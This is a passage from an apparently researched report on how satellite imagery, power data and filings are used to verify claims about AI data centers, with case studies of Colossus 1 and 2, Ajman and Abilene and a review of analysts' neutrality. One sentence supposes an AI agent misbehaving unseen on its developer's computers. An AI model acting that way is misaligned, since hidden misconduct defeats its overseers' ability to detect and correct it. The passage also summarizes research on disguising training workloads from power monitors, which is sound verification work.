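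The method worked because of that pollution. Gauld and colleagues say they could not have detected emissions at the permitted level. A site with clean turbines would leave no visible plume, and a site that used grid electricity would have no plume of its own. TEMPO also doesn't cover China, though the researchers think other satellites could support similar work elsewhere.

The distinction between installed and running equipment also affects commercial databases. Cleanview lists 1.8 gigawatts of "active power" at Colossus 2, while Epoch AI estimates 946 MW of IT power. The turbines installed by August 2026 had a combined rating of 1,771 MW, according to state records cited by Gauld and colleagues. Cleanview's figure may therefore describe what the turbines could supply rather than what the data center used.

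Electricity records would be more direct evidence, but analysts can rarely get them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that governments could obtain grid data through espionage or install measuring devices. Neither method would give outsiders evidence they could publish unless the sender agreed to release the readings. The records also would not show what the power was used for. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smelters, chip factories and bitcoin mines also draw steady power around the clock. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as the 500 MW site in the example.

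### Who uses the site, and for what

An analyst who knows that a data center is running AI chips may still not know which company is using them, because the owner, operator and user can be different companies. The current version of Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. For Google's site in Omaha, Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative.

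Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's first data center in Memphis, shows that a data center can change users without any outward sign. In May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all of the site's computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, an image from June 15 showed no major change since February, apart from some solar panels nearby. Epoch AI assumed that Anthropic had taken over by June 1 because the announcement promised access within the month.

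It is just as hard to learn whether a site is training models or running finished ones for users (inference), because both can use the same chips and cooling. But they draw power differently, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). Training keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, while the power used for inference rises and falls with users' daily and weekly habits.

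Training also causes rapid swings in power use. Thousands of chips calculate together, then wait while they exchange results, so their power use drops at the same time. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 model caused swings of tens of megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) models such swings but notes a lack of real-world data on them.

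A sensor close enough to the chips can distinguish training from inference quite clearly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a current probe on a single Nvidia H200 and recorded its power use in five-second samples. Their software separated training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, including on models new to it. They then disguised training as inference in four ways. After they strengthened the software against such disguises, it caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of the four, even though each was new to the software when tested.

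A government would want to make the same distinction for a whole data center, where many jobs run at once. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a method for finding the regular rhythm of one large training run among smaller jobs, and calculates how much an operator would have to spend to hide the run. But its power data come from a mathematical model, and the method needs a meter at the site. Outside analysts can't get a comparable measurement from satellite images, because thermal images taken weeks apart can't record changes that happen within seconds.

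A data center's size and location may still suggest whether it is used for training. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) reports that companies commonly design AI data centers for either training or inference. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) says that inference sites currently look different from training campuses and may spread into cities to be closer to users. It also says that large stores of data could instead keep inference on the same campuses as training. A huge remote campus is therefore more likely to be used for some training than a small urban data center, but an analyst could not tell from this whether a particular run had started in March.

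### Estimating the size of a training run

A notice about a training run might state how much computing it will use. Analysts estimate this in two main ways, with C standing for the total number of arithmetic operations:

C ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

C = number of chips × seconds × peak operations per second per chip × utilization

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and the active ones are those it uses to process a given token (a short piece of text). Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves.

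DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model for analysts to use both formulas. The model has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The 2.788 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported would allow about 2 × 10²⁵ operations at the chips' 8-bit peak, so utilization was about 17 percent. An analyst who knew only the chip-hours and assumed 40 percent utilization would have overestimated the run's compute by a factor of 2.4.

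Developers of closed models, which outsiders can use but not download, seldom publish parameter or token counts. Analysts then have to estimate training compute from the number of chips used and how long they ran, or by comparing the model's test scores with those of models whose training is better documented. Test scores are a weak guide because better training methods can raise them without more compute.

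Disclosures about data centers help only a little. In its May 2026 announcement, Anthropic said that Colossus 1 had more than 300 MW and over 220,000 chips. Epoch AI puts the chips' combined capacity at 276,000 H100e. A training run using the whole site for 90 days at 30 percent utilization would total about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, while one using half the site for 30 days at 17 percent would total less than a tenth of that. Outsiders can't tell from the site's size which is more likely, so such disclosures give them an upper limit on the computation used to train a 2026 model there, but not a useful estimate.

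An analyst could at least check whether a declared run was possible. Suppose the sender announces a run of 10²⁷ operations at the 500 MW site. At 30 percent utilization, it would take about 33 days with chips like those at Colossus 2, or 81 days with older chips like those at Horinger. A claim that the older chips had finished in two weeks would be suspect. A claim of three months would be credible, but the analyst could not tell from this calculation whether the chips had spent that time on the declared run or on something else.

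### Capability levels and incidents

Outsiders can test whether a released model has a particular ability. A high score is good evidence that it does, provided the test questions were not in its training data. A low score is less informative, because testers may have used the model badly or the developer may have disabled some abilities before release. Neither result shows when the model first reached that level, which could have been months before release. For an unreleased model, outsiders depend on the developer's account or on evaluators the developer has invited.

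Incidents leave evidence outside the laboratory only if they affect someone else. If an intruder shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital's records might show how they got in. Proving that the intruder was an AI agent would be harder, since a person with the same software could leave similar traces. If an agent misbehaved only on its developer's computers, outsiders might never learn of it unless an employee told them.

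### How a declared site can mislead

A sender could exaggerate its progress by building a data center without installing the chips. Epoch AI's cost model attributes $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power to construction and $26 billion to servers and networking. A 500 MW site would therefore cost about $19 billion fully equipped and about $6 billion without the computing equipment. The deception would still be expensive, though the buildings would keep their value if the owner meant to fill them later.

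Data centers often look operational before they are, even when the builder is honest. At Horinger, an analyst who relied only on counting Building 4's cooling towers would have added the building's capacity two months too soon. Once the fans are turning, many racks may still be empty or idle.

Changes to equipment can also lead outsiders to infer a cut in capacity that did not happen. In September 2025, the operator of Colossus 1 was replacing some of its chillers with cooling towers. Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the site's capacity from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e, then restored it in November, when a new substation was due to supply power. Epoch AI did not report that any chips were removed. If the operator had sent a notice declaring constant capacity throughout, the notice might have been correct even though the outside estimate fell by nearly a quarter.

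A notice can also be accurate about every building and still leave out much of a country's computing capacity. ChinaTalk's estimates imply that Chinese companies rent more than a third of their computing capacity abroad. A Chinese developer could move a training run to rented chips in Malaysia, and images of its declared site at home would not change. If the agreement covered only data centers on the notifying country's territory, the move would not violate it.

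### Whether outsiders can confirm a pause

A construction pause is relatively easy to check. Epoch AI's images showed that Microsoft had stopped building the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025. In April 2026, Cleanview examined images of Project Matador, a data center planned by Fermi America. The company's website said that the first stage of construction was complete, which might have meant groundwork, but the images showed that no data center buildings had started to rise, and monthly comparisons showed no progress.

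However, a canceled project does not always leave an empty site. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI dropped a plan to expand at Abilene, after which Microsoft made a deal with Crusoe for the adjacent 900 MW site. If OpenAI had given notice of its decision, outsiders could have mistaken the continued construction next door for a broken promise.

Public satellite images could not have confirmed the training pauses that AI laboratories announced in 2026. Epoch AI's record of Colossus 1 has a four-month gap between its February and June images, long enough for a two-week pause to begin and end unseen. More frequent images would not help much, because a developer that stopped training could use the same chips to serve customers, and the cooling equipment would keep running. Even a visible drop in heat could be due to maintenance.

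Power readings from inside the site might reveal the change, but the laboratory or its data center operator would have to provide them. Reporters could ask employees whether work had stopped, and several consistent accounts would be some evidence that it had. The reporters would still have trouble showing that the laboratory had not moved the work to another site.

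## How accurate the analysts have been about data centers

The recipient of the example notice could consult outside analysts before the third quarter to judge whether the site would open on time, and again afterwards to check whether it had opened at the declared size. Analysts have a better record on the second task. Their checks of what already existed at a site have mostly proved correct, but several of their forecasts gave dates that were too early, partly because they relied on the builders' own dates.

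### Musk's gigawatt claim

On January 17, 2026, Elon Musk posted on X that xAI's Colossus 2 supercomputer was operational. He called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and promised an upgrade to 1.5 gigawatts in April. Two days later, Epoch AI posted that the data center was running but probably wouldn't reach one gigawatt until May, because it lacked the cooling to run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter. Its analysts had found only about 350 megawatts of cooling capacity. The Ukrainian technology site ITC.ua quotes both posts.

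One gigawatt is nearly three times 350 MW, a larger gap than the method's known errors can explain. PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI* reports that Epoch AI, around that time, gave an 80 percent chance that the true value lay between 66 and 150 percent of its estimate, or 231 to 525 MW for an estimate of 350 MW. Fan speed, the largest uncertainty in the cooling model, could at most double the figure to 700 MW. If errors followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, analysts would estimate 350 MW or less for a site with a gigawatt of cooling about once in 2,000 cases. Analysts make gross mistakes more often than that, because they can overlook or misidentify equipment, as they did at Fairwater, but an error of this size would still be surprising.

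Musk didn't say what kind of power he meant. The most generous reading is facility power. At a peak PUE of 1.4, one gigawatt of facility power corresponds to about 714 MW of IT power, which is still twice what 350 MW of cooling could support.

SemiAnalysis looked at electricity instead of cooling and reached a similar result, which supports Epoch AI's finding. The Tom's Hardware article *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute than Google's entire lifetime* reports SemiAnalysis's estimate that Colossus 2 had only 0.4 gigawatts of power generation in January. But the article appeared in November, long after SpaceX had published its own figures, so it can't count as a second prediction.

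### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and soon began preparing to sell shares to the public. Companies can be held liable for false statements in the documents required for such a sale, which makes those documents better evidence than a post on X. In its first confidential draft registration statement, dated March 30, SpaceX gave Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 a combined 0.7 gigawatts of "compute power". Epoch AI estimates Colossus 1 at about 0.3 gigawatts, which would leave about 0.4 for Colossus 2. SpaceX's figure, given ten weeks after Musk's post, therefore implied that Colossus 2 had less than half the power he had claimed. In the same draft, SpaceX nevertheless described xAI as the first company to deploy a "gigawatt-scale" training cluster.

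SpaceX gave more detail in its second confidential draft, *DRS/A #1*, on May 7. It filed publicly on May 20 (Fortune, 2026) and amended that filing on June 1 (*S-1/A#1*). The second draft and the amendment both list about 210 MW of compute power for Colossus 2's first cluster, 220 MW for the second, and over 400 MW more for a next phase that was not yet fully operational. The first two figures add up to 430 MW, which fits the March total.

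SpaceX says the first cluster took 91 days to bring online and the second took 64, but it gives no calendar dates. Epoch AI matched the clusters to satellite images and dated the first to October 19, 2025, and the second to April 6, 2026. If those dates are right, Colossus 2 had about 239 MW of IT power when Musk made his claim.

But the second date could be too late. If SpaceX had started on the second cluster as soon as the first was running on October 19, the 64 days would have ended on December 22. Colossus 2 would have had about 490 MW of IT power by the time of the post. That is still less than half of what Musk claimed, or about two-thirds if he meant facility power.

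The filings therefore disprove Musk's claim more clearly than they show how accurate Epoch AI's estimate was. That estimate, 350 MW, is 46 percent above the lower possible value and 29 percent below the higher one. If the lower value is right, the excess may be cooling that was ready before the chips were. If the higher value is right, the analysts either missed some cooling or underestimated the capacity of what they saw.

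Epoch AI's January finding counts as a test of its accuracy because it published the finding ten weeks before SpaceX's first draft. Its current power figures for the same site don't count, because Epoch AI now derives them from the public filing and they would almost automatically match it. Epoch AI still uses images to help date the work, and concluded from them that the third phase was running by June 15.

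A later disclosure allows a partial check of that conclusion. SpaceX gave its total capacity as 1.4 gigawatts in its second-quarter report, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI's estimates for the two Memphis sites add up to 1.286 gigawatts of IT power, 8 percent less. The figures are close, but it is unclear which kind of power SpaceX meant. Epoch AI's estimates are equivalent to about 1.1 gigawatts of server power or 1.5 to 1.8 gigawatts of facility power.

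| Date in 2026 | Source | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 17 | Musk | 1 GW | Colossus 2, type of power not stated |
| January 19 | Epoch AI | 350 MW | Cooling at Colossus 2 |
| March 30 | SpaceX | 0.7 GW | Compute power at both sites |
| May 7 | SpaceX | About 1.0 GW | Compute power at both sites |
| June 15 | Epoch AI | 946 MW | IT power at Colossus 2, using SpaceX's figures |
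| Second quarter | SpaceX, in The Decoder | 1.4 GW | Whole company, type of power not stated |

An estimate from 2025 comes closer to a numerical test. La Opinión's *El nuevo centro de datos de Elon Musk consume tanta energía electrica* (2026), drawing on SemiAnalysis, reports that Colossus 2 had 200 MW of cooling six months after construction began. Epoch AI estimated the same amount from its September 2025 image. The first cluster needed about 239 MW of IT power, so both estimates were about 16 percent too low, although xAI may have added chillers between September and October. Jacobs's *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center boom* notes that, besides images, Epoch AI cited Musk's statement that 110,000 GB200s were operating there.

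Musk's claim may have become true later in the year. On September 25 he said that Colossus 2 had 550,000 chips working, according to Tom's Hardware. Those chips would need about 1.05 gigawatts of compute power, based on the power per chip in SpaceX's filing. The upgrade he promised for April is taking longer. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 1.5 gigawatts of IT power in February 2027.

### How the press repeated the finding

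Several outlets reported that Colossus 2 was far below a gigawatt, but all of them relied on Epoch AI's post. Tom's Hardware covered the finding, 3DTested carried a copy of its article, and ITC.ua credited Tom's Hardware as its source. None of them estimated the cooling independently. The copies also introduced small errors. For example, 3DTested dated Musk's announcement to January 19, the day of Epoch AI's reply.

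Other outlets repeated Musk's figure of 1 GW. La Opinión did so on January 20, a day after Epoch AI had disputed it. Ткаченко's article, *Musk's company is the first in the world to exceed the 1 GW threshold for AI computing*, even cited Epoch AI's analysts as the source of the figure. The same article reports that seven 35 MW gas turbines were supplying the site, a total of 245 MW, or about a quarter of a gigawatt.

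The news articles that week rested on one claim by the owner and one estimate by outsiders, but an official who found several articles on each side could have concluded that experts disagreed. To learn how much support a finding has, a government would need to trace each article to the images or documents behind it.

### Steelwork at Ajman

At the Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates, analysts had the simpler task of judging how far construction had progressed. Khazna, the company building it, planned 20 data halls of 5 MW each. The Federation of American Scientists study compared Khazna's announcements with satellite images from May 2024 to November 2025.

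Khazna's first announcement was accurate. On October 15, 2024, the company reported that it had broken ground, and a free Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed earth inside it. On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from April 3 shows that builders had not finished the foundations and that large stretches of ground at the eastern end were bare.

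Builders can do a lot in the 18 days between that image and the press release, so the image alone leaves a little doubt. Images from May 28 and June 10 remove it because they show workers still laying the base of the building. If the thin metal supports in later images are the steel structures, they were not nearing completion until August, four months after the announcement. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures."

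Khazna's schedule also slipped. In October 2024 it promised that the data center would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, less than a year later. By April 2025, it had set December 2026 as the date for the "initial project phase". An analyst could have doubted the first date without any images, because the usual time from concept to commissioning is 18 to 30 months, according to the study.

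The Ajman images are good evidence against one statement about visible construction work. The study didn't estimate the site's power, so the case can't show how accurate such an estimate would have been. Khazna hasn't confirmed the analyst's reading, whereas SpaceX's filings confirmed the main point about Colossus 2. But anyone can look at the Ajman images and see bare ground where the steel should be.

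### Turbines at Colossus 1

Outsiders found more gas turbines at Colossus 1 than xAI had permission for. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, xAI was offered permits in 2024 for 15 temporary turbines. By April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35, which the study calls a clear violation. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October 19 showed 12.

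The photographs that revealed the 35 turbines were taken from an aircraft on a flight for the Southern Environmental Law Center, which was specifically interested in the turbines. Residents of Memphis or their lawyers can arrange such a flight, but a foreign government generally can't arrange one over a rival's territory. According to the study, satellite images could also have supported the count, and its own count in October suggests that this is right. Even so, someone would have had to buy a sharp image of the site at the right time and count the turbines.

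Counting turbines is more reliable than estimating power because it doesn't require a model of how each unit performs. xAI removed some of the turbines, which suggests that the critics had counted correctly.

### Five forecasts of a gigawatt

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast the months in which five American data centers would "likely" cross one gigawatt of facility power. The headline of its press release, *Five AI Data Centers Will Hit 1 GW in 2026* (2025), was more confident.

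No independent body scores these forecasts. Epoch AI judges its own predictions by estimating when each site crosses the threshold, so any error in its power estimates also affects those dates.

| Site | Forecast for 2026 | Outcome | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January | Reached, month unclear | Epoch AI |
| Colossus 2 | February | Missed; reached between April 6 and June 15 | Epoch AI, using SpaceX's figures |
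| Fayetteville | March | Unclear; forecast was "borderline" | Epoch AI |
| Prometheus | May | Unclear; Epoch AI changed the site's boundary | Epoch AI |
| Abilene | July | About 300 MW in April; July result unclear | Epoch AI, after a post by Oracle |

The result is clearest for Colossus 2. Epoch AI's timeline gives the site 490 MW of IT power on April 6, or at most about 690 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4. It gives 946 MW of IT power on June 15, or at least 1,135 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2. The site therefore crossed one gigawatt of facility power between those dates, which is between five weeks and three and a half months after the end of February.

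Epoch AI's forecast of February 2026 matched xAI's own schedule at the time, which projected 12 months from the start of construction to one gigawatt. Land clearing had begun on February 28, 2025, and the work took between 13 and 15.5 months. In January 2026, after examining the cooling equipment, Epoch AI moved its forecast to May, which fits the later record and was more accurate than xAI's schedule. May is plausible because the site needed between half and three-quarters of the third phase running to reach one gigawatt of facility power.

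Epoch AI also expected Colossus 2 to be the most powerful AI data center of 2026, with 1.4 million H100 equivalents. It was right about the ranking, but its latest estimate of the site's capacity is 1.1 million. If Musk's September count of 550,000 chips is accurate, the site has since reached about 1.4 million H100 equivalents.

Epoch AI puts New Carlisle at about 1.1 gigawatts, so the site did cross the one-gigawatt threshold, but that figure doesn't show whether it did so in January. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) includes New Carlisle among the sites that have held the record for computing capacity, which is consistent with rapid growth but doesn't show when the site reached one gigawatt of power.

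The forecast for Microsoft's site in Fayetteville, Georgia, was hard to test from the start. Epoch AI described the site as "borderline 1 GW", but the error is up to a factor of 1.4 in most cases, so an estimate of one gigawatt could mean anything from 0.7 to 1.4 gigawatts. According to Cottier, the site, which Microsoft calls Fairwater Atlanta, once held the record for computing capacity, but a site with efficient chips could do so without reaching a gigawatt.

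Meta's Prometheus site had an estimated 691 MW in November 2025, so it needed about 45 percent more power to reach the one gigawatt forecast for May. In April, however, Epoch AI narrowed its definition of the site, so anyone scoring the forecast would first have to decide which buildings it covered. The original site would probably have reached one gigawatt early if the smaller one had reached it in May, and could still have reached it on time if the smaller one had not.

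Epoch AI estimates the eight buildings at Abilene at 147 MW each, so reaching one gigawatt requires seven of them. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI reported that four were operating and projected that the whole site would be complete in the third quarter. Five days later, after Oracle's post, it lowered its count of operating buildings to two and projected that four would be operating in late May. Crusoe and Oracle would then have needed to start up three more in about two months to meet the July forecast of one gigawatt.

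Opening dates are hard to estimate partly because a building can look finished long before it opens. Epoch AI assumes by default that a data center starts operating 150 days after its roof is completed, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing. Electricians and technicians use that time to fit out the building, install the racks and connect the network. If they take two months more or less than usual, the satellite images may look the same, but the opening will often fall in a different quarter.

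An analyst could therefore probably tell months ahead if the schedule in the example notice was unrealistic. If the site still had no roof at the start of July, it would be very unlikely to open by the end of September. If it already had a roof and cooling, it could plausibly open in the third or fourth quarter, and images would do little to help the analyst tell which.

Even so, analysts' revised forecasts seem to be more accurate than companies' first announcements. Khazna moved its date by more than a year, and Musk will reach 1.5 gigawatts about ten months later than he promised if Epoch AI's current forecast is right. Epoch AI has had to move dates too. It once expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be fully running by September 2027 and now expects this in 2028.

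### Delays at sites due in 2026

In April 2026, SynMax estimated that about 40 percent of American AI data center projects due for completion that year risked finishing more than three months late. The Financial Times published the estimate, and Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction sites* summarized it. SynMax checks satellite images for milestones such as cleared land and foundations, then compares them with permits, public statements and interviews.

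One example was a ten-building campus in Shackelford County, Texas, which Oracle is to equip for OpenAI. The project was due for delivery in the second half of 2026. Images from early April showed six cleared plots, with signs of construction on only one. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. SynMax also saw only one building under construction at another OpenAI site, in Milam County.

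The companies denied that they were behind. OpenAI called its construction program "on schedule", Oracle said each data center it was developing for OpenAI was on time, and SB Energy, the developer in Milam County, gave a similar answer. But construction executives described shortages of electricians and pipe fitters.

Epoch AI examined the same two sites that month and saw much the same thing, but did not describe either as late in its report. It expected both campuses to be complete in the fourth quarter of 2028. For Shackelford County, it cited a late 2026 delivery date from the developer, Vantage, but only for the first building. Regulatory filings gave October 2026 for the first building in Milam County.

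Much of this dispute is therefore about which deadline applies. If OpenAI had promised ten buildings by the end of 2026, the site in Shackelford County was already far too late in April, but it could still have been on time if Vantage had promised only one. But SynMax and Vantage also disagreed about the first building, which SynMax thought would probably be delayed until 2027. A developer can also deliver a finished building before Oracle has installed the chips, so a building delivered on time may not yet be operating.

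Nobody could fully score SynMax's forecast by December 2026, because a project due at the end of that month could not be more than three months late until the end of March 2027. Vantage's date for its first building had not yet passed either. It is unclear whether SB Energy delivered its first building in October. Of OpenAI's sites, Abilene offers the best evidence of delay so far. In April, OpenAI described "rapid progress" there, while Epoch AI halved its estimate of the site's operating capacity.

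Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026), published on April 28, announced another estimate, from a white paper written with Marex, a financial services company. Stephen Lezak, one of the white paper's authors, described a significant share of announced capacity as "'bragawatts', not real assets". The authors think prices for copper, transformers and electrical steel reflect the announcements more than the likely pace of construction.

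SynMax's 40 percent falls within the Oxford range, but the agreement is weak evidence for either estimate because the studies measured different things. SynMax counted projects due in 2026 that risked a delay of more than three months, while the Oxford figure covers planned data centers that are behind schedule. SynMax and Marex, which funds the Oxford research program, also have commercial reasons to draw attention to delays. SynMax sells construction tracking, and Marex serves clients who trade in the commodities concerned. A company or government accused of delay would surely point out these interests, although they don't make the estimates wrong.

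### Where Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis differ

Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis both use satellite images to track the largest AI data centers, but have ranked them differently. In 2025, SemiAnalysis forecast that xAI would have more data center capacity for a single training cluster than Meta or Anthropic by the third quarter. According to La Opinión, a SemiAnalysis chart for September 2025 showed xAI's training capacity as second only to OpenAI's. Cottier wrote for Epoch AI in June 2026 that New Carlisle, Fairwater Atlanta and Prometheus had each held the record at some point after Colossus 1 opened.

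SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI were measuring different things, so their descriptions of Colossus 2 could both be right. SemiAnalysis counted data center capacity that was ready for chips, and warned that the chips would start working later. Epoch AI recorded computing capacity, which depends on the number and type of chips installed. In September 2025, Colossus 2 had cooling for 200 MW, so SemiAnalysis could count it as a large data center, but in Epoch AI's timeline it had no computing capacity until October 19.

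Later comparisons have the same problem. TechRadar's *SpaceX's AI expansion faces a major electricity challenge* reports that SemiAnalysis expected power generation at Colossus 2 to reach 2.4 gigawatts by December 2026. Epoch AI forecast 1.5 gigawatts of IT power for February 2027, which equals about 2.1 gigawatts of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4. Operators also keep some generating capacity in reserve, which could account for the remaining difference.

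A government that received conflicting figures from the two groups would first have to find out what each had measured. If one reported buildings ready for 500 MW of equipment and the other reported chips using 300 MW, the site might be partly full. Unless the government paid for SemiAnalysis's data, it would often have to rely on press summaries, which can be unreliable. Tom's Hardware, for example, at first attributed the SpaceX analysis to SemiAccurate, a different publication, then named SemiAnalysis later in the same article.

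### How far this record can be trusted

The outside analysts were right in all three checks on existing sites, but three is a very small sample. If analysts got such checks wrong one time in three, they would still get three in a row right about 30 percent of the time. Two of the sites are in Memphis and had the same owner, so they provide less varied evidence than three unrelated sites would.

These cases also became tests for reasons that favored the analysts. Musk's claim was conspicuous and overstated the site's power by at least about 50 percent, and residents were already worried about the turbines. If a company overstated its capacity by 20 percent, fewer people would notice, and an analyst who checked often couldn't detect the error. Estimates that nobody disputes are seldom checked, so an analyst could be wrong about an obscure site for years.

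The test at Colossus 2 was possible only because SpaceX decided to sell shares and had to describe its data centers to investors. Most private companies don't publish such figures, and public ones often give a total for the whole company rather than for each site. When a company does publish information, Epoch AI usually adds it to its database, which makes the database more accurate but leaves fewer estimates to test.

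None of the three sites is in China, the country whose declarations the US government would most want to check. Epoch AI has described Horinger in more detail than any other Chinese site, but Huawei hasn't published a power figure for each building that analysts' estimates could be checked against. Analysts may be just as good at counting cooling towers there as in Tennessee, but they have fewer permits and company filings to help them catch their mistakes.

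## Whether rival governments could accept the analysts as neutral

An analyst with a good record can still be useless in a dispute if the government whose declaration is in doubt dismisses the analyst as working for the other side. If an American institute reported that a Chinese site had only half its declared power, officials in Beijing could cite the institute's donors, its customers and the owners of the satellites it relied on as reasons to distrust the report.

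### Five tests of neutrality

A fully neutral analyst would have:

- independence from both governments and from the companies whose sites it describes;
- a roughly equal view of both countries;
- methods that others can repeat;
- a willingness to publish findings that are unwelcome at home;
- protection from pressure by governments, donors and customers.

The table applies these tests to a nonprofit, a consultancy, an imagery firm and a newsroom.

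| Test | Epoch AI (nonprofit) | SemiAnalysis (consultancy) | SynMax (imagery firm) | Financial Times (newsroom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Partial: AI companies are clients, but neither government is a listed one | Weak: sells to companies it tracks | Weak: sells to investors, suppliers and builders | Fairly good, but relied on SynMax's data |
| Equal view | Weak: mostly American sites | Unclear: covers China, but the data are private | Weak: published findings are about American sites | Weak: its main findings here are about American sites |
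| Repeatable methods | Good for power, weaker for chips | Weak: only clients see the data | Weak: only clients see most of the data | Partial: others can question the same companies |
| Unwelcome findings | Yes, about xAI and OpenAI | Yes, about xAI | Yes, about OpenAI's sites | Yes, about OpenAI's sites |
| Protection from pressure | Partial: one donor provides most of the donations | Partial: large customers could leave | Partial: large customers could leave | Fairly good: long-established and not American |

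Analysts' weak independence matters less if others can repeat their work. A government that can obtain the same images, count the same chillers and arrive at the same 410 MW has little reason to care who published the figure first. It has more reason to care when a result depends on private data or judgment, as estimates of the chips inside a building usually do.

Epoch AI does best on repeatability. It publishes its formulas and its calculations for individual sites, and it even released its commissioned satellite images for free (Epoch AI, 2025). However, the Federation of American Scientists study notes that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyze the images. Two people could therefore use the same formula and get different results if one mistakes a condenser for a cooling tower.

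### Epoch AI's donors and clients

Epoch AI depends heavily on one donor, Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists donations of $70,000 or more. Those from Coefficient Giving since 2022 add up to about $47.8 million, or roughly 96 percent of the total for listed donations with a stated amount. They include $2.74 million for the public data center tracker in March 2026 and $22.7 million for general support that October. Epoch AI would struggle to replace that money quickly, which gives the donor potential influence.

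The institute also does paid work. Its listed clients include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, the European Union's AI Office and a British government department. Neither the US nor the Chinese government is on the list, although Epoch AI may leave out contracts worth less than $30,000. It says it doesn't lobby or recommend policies, and when choosing partners it looks for full editorial independence over anything it publishes. But it keeps some government work on sensitive topics private. A rival government would probably want to know which governments had commissioned it.

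Epoch AI also holds semiconductor and AI stocks in a diversified portfolio. It argues that gains on these stocks would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. The size of the holding is not public, so it is hard to judge how much Epoch AI would gain from reporting that AI construction was going well.

Epoch AI's best-known conflict of interest concerned mathematics rather than data centers. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems for testing AI models. On December 20, OpenAI presented its o3 model, which scored 25.2 percent on them, up from a previous best of 2.0 percent. The public learned only around then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, as the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work,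 according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

Epoch AI replied in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see all the solutions except those to a set of 50. The contract required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before naming it publicly. Epoch AI asked before the November announcement but received permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. However, the contract had not stopped Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, and the institute accepted that it should have been more open with them.

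In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote that OpenAI's special access had reduced confidence in the results for OpenAI's models. He promised that, for future benchmarks, Epoch AI would name the funders at release, keep ownership and give AI companies equal access.

A Chinese official could fairly point out that Epoch AI once accepted a contract that let OpenAI decide when the public would learn of OpenAI's role, and that OpenAI uses several of the largest data centers Epoch AI tracks. But Epoch AI's treatment of its clients' data centers is some evidence of independence. It evaluated models for xAI in 2025, and in January 2026 it publicly contradicted Elon Musk's claim about xAI's Colossus 2. In April it halved its estimate of the operating capacity at OpenAI's Abilene site. OpenAI also gave it two contracts in 2026, and Epoch AI includes both on its public list.

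### Customers who are also subjects

SemiAnalysis sells its data to some of the companies the data describe. Its *Datacenter Industry Model* covers more than 6,000 facilities and 200 companies, and the buyers include hyperscalers, chip companies and investors. An employee quoted in InfoQ's *AI Hardware Tokenomics* said that selling research products is the core of the business.

This arrangement gives SemiAnalysis a reason to be accurate, since its customers know their own sites and would notice mistakes. It could also make the firm reluctant to embarrass a large customer in public. An outside government couldn't easily tell which incentive was stronger. The model also divides OpenAI's and Anthropic's capacity in each building between training and inference, which satellite images can't show. This breakdown would be valuable to the recipient of a notice, but SemiAnalysis doesn't publicly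 explain how its analysts arrive at it.

SynMax has a similar business. Its *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) is written for data center investors, suppliers and builders. *Placing the Bust* advertises a report at $4,500 per user or $15,000 per company, free to subscribers of Vulcan, SynMax's construction tracking service. When the Financial Times reported on delayed projects, SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* claimed that subscribers already knew which sites were late and by how much. A government that relied on the press would therefore have learned of a delay later than investors who could trade on it.

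SynMax also says that its analysis is purely observational, without interviews or permit reviews, yet press accounts of the same forecast mention both. The newspaper may have added them, but anyone trying to repeat the work would need to know whether it did. They would also need more than the images, because SynMax compares those with benchmarks from the research group IIR Energy, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*.

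The Financial Times, a British newspaper owned by the Japanese company Nikkei, has less of a stake in the result. It gave the companies a chance to respond, which made the article fairer, but the estimate of the delays still came from SynMax.

### Who controls the images

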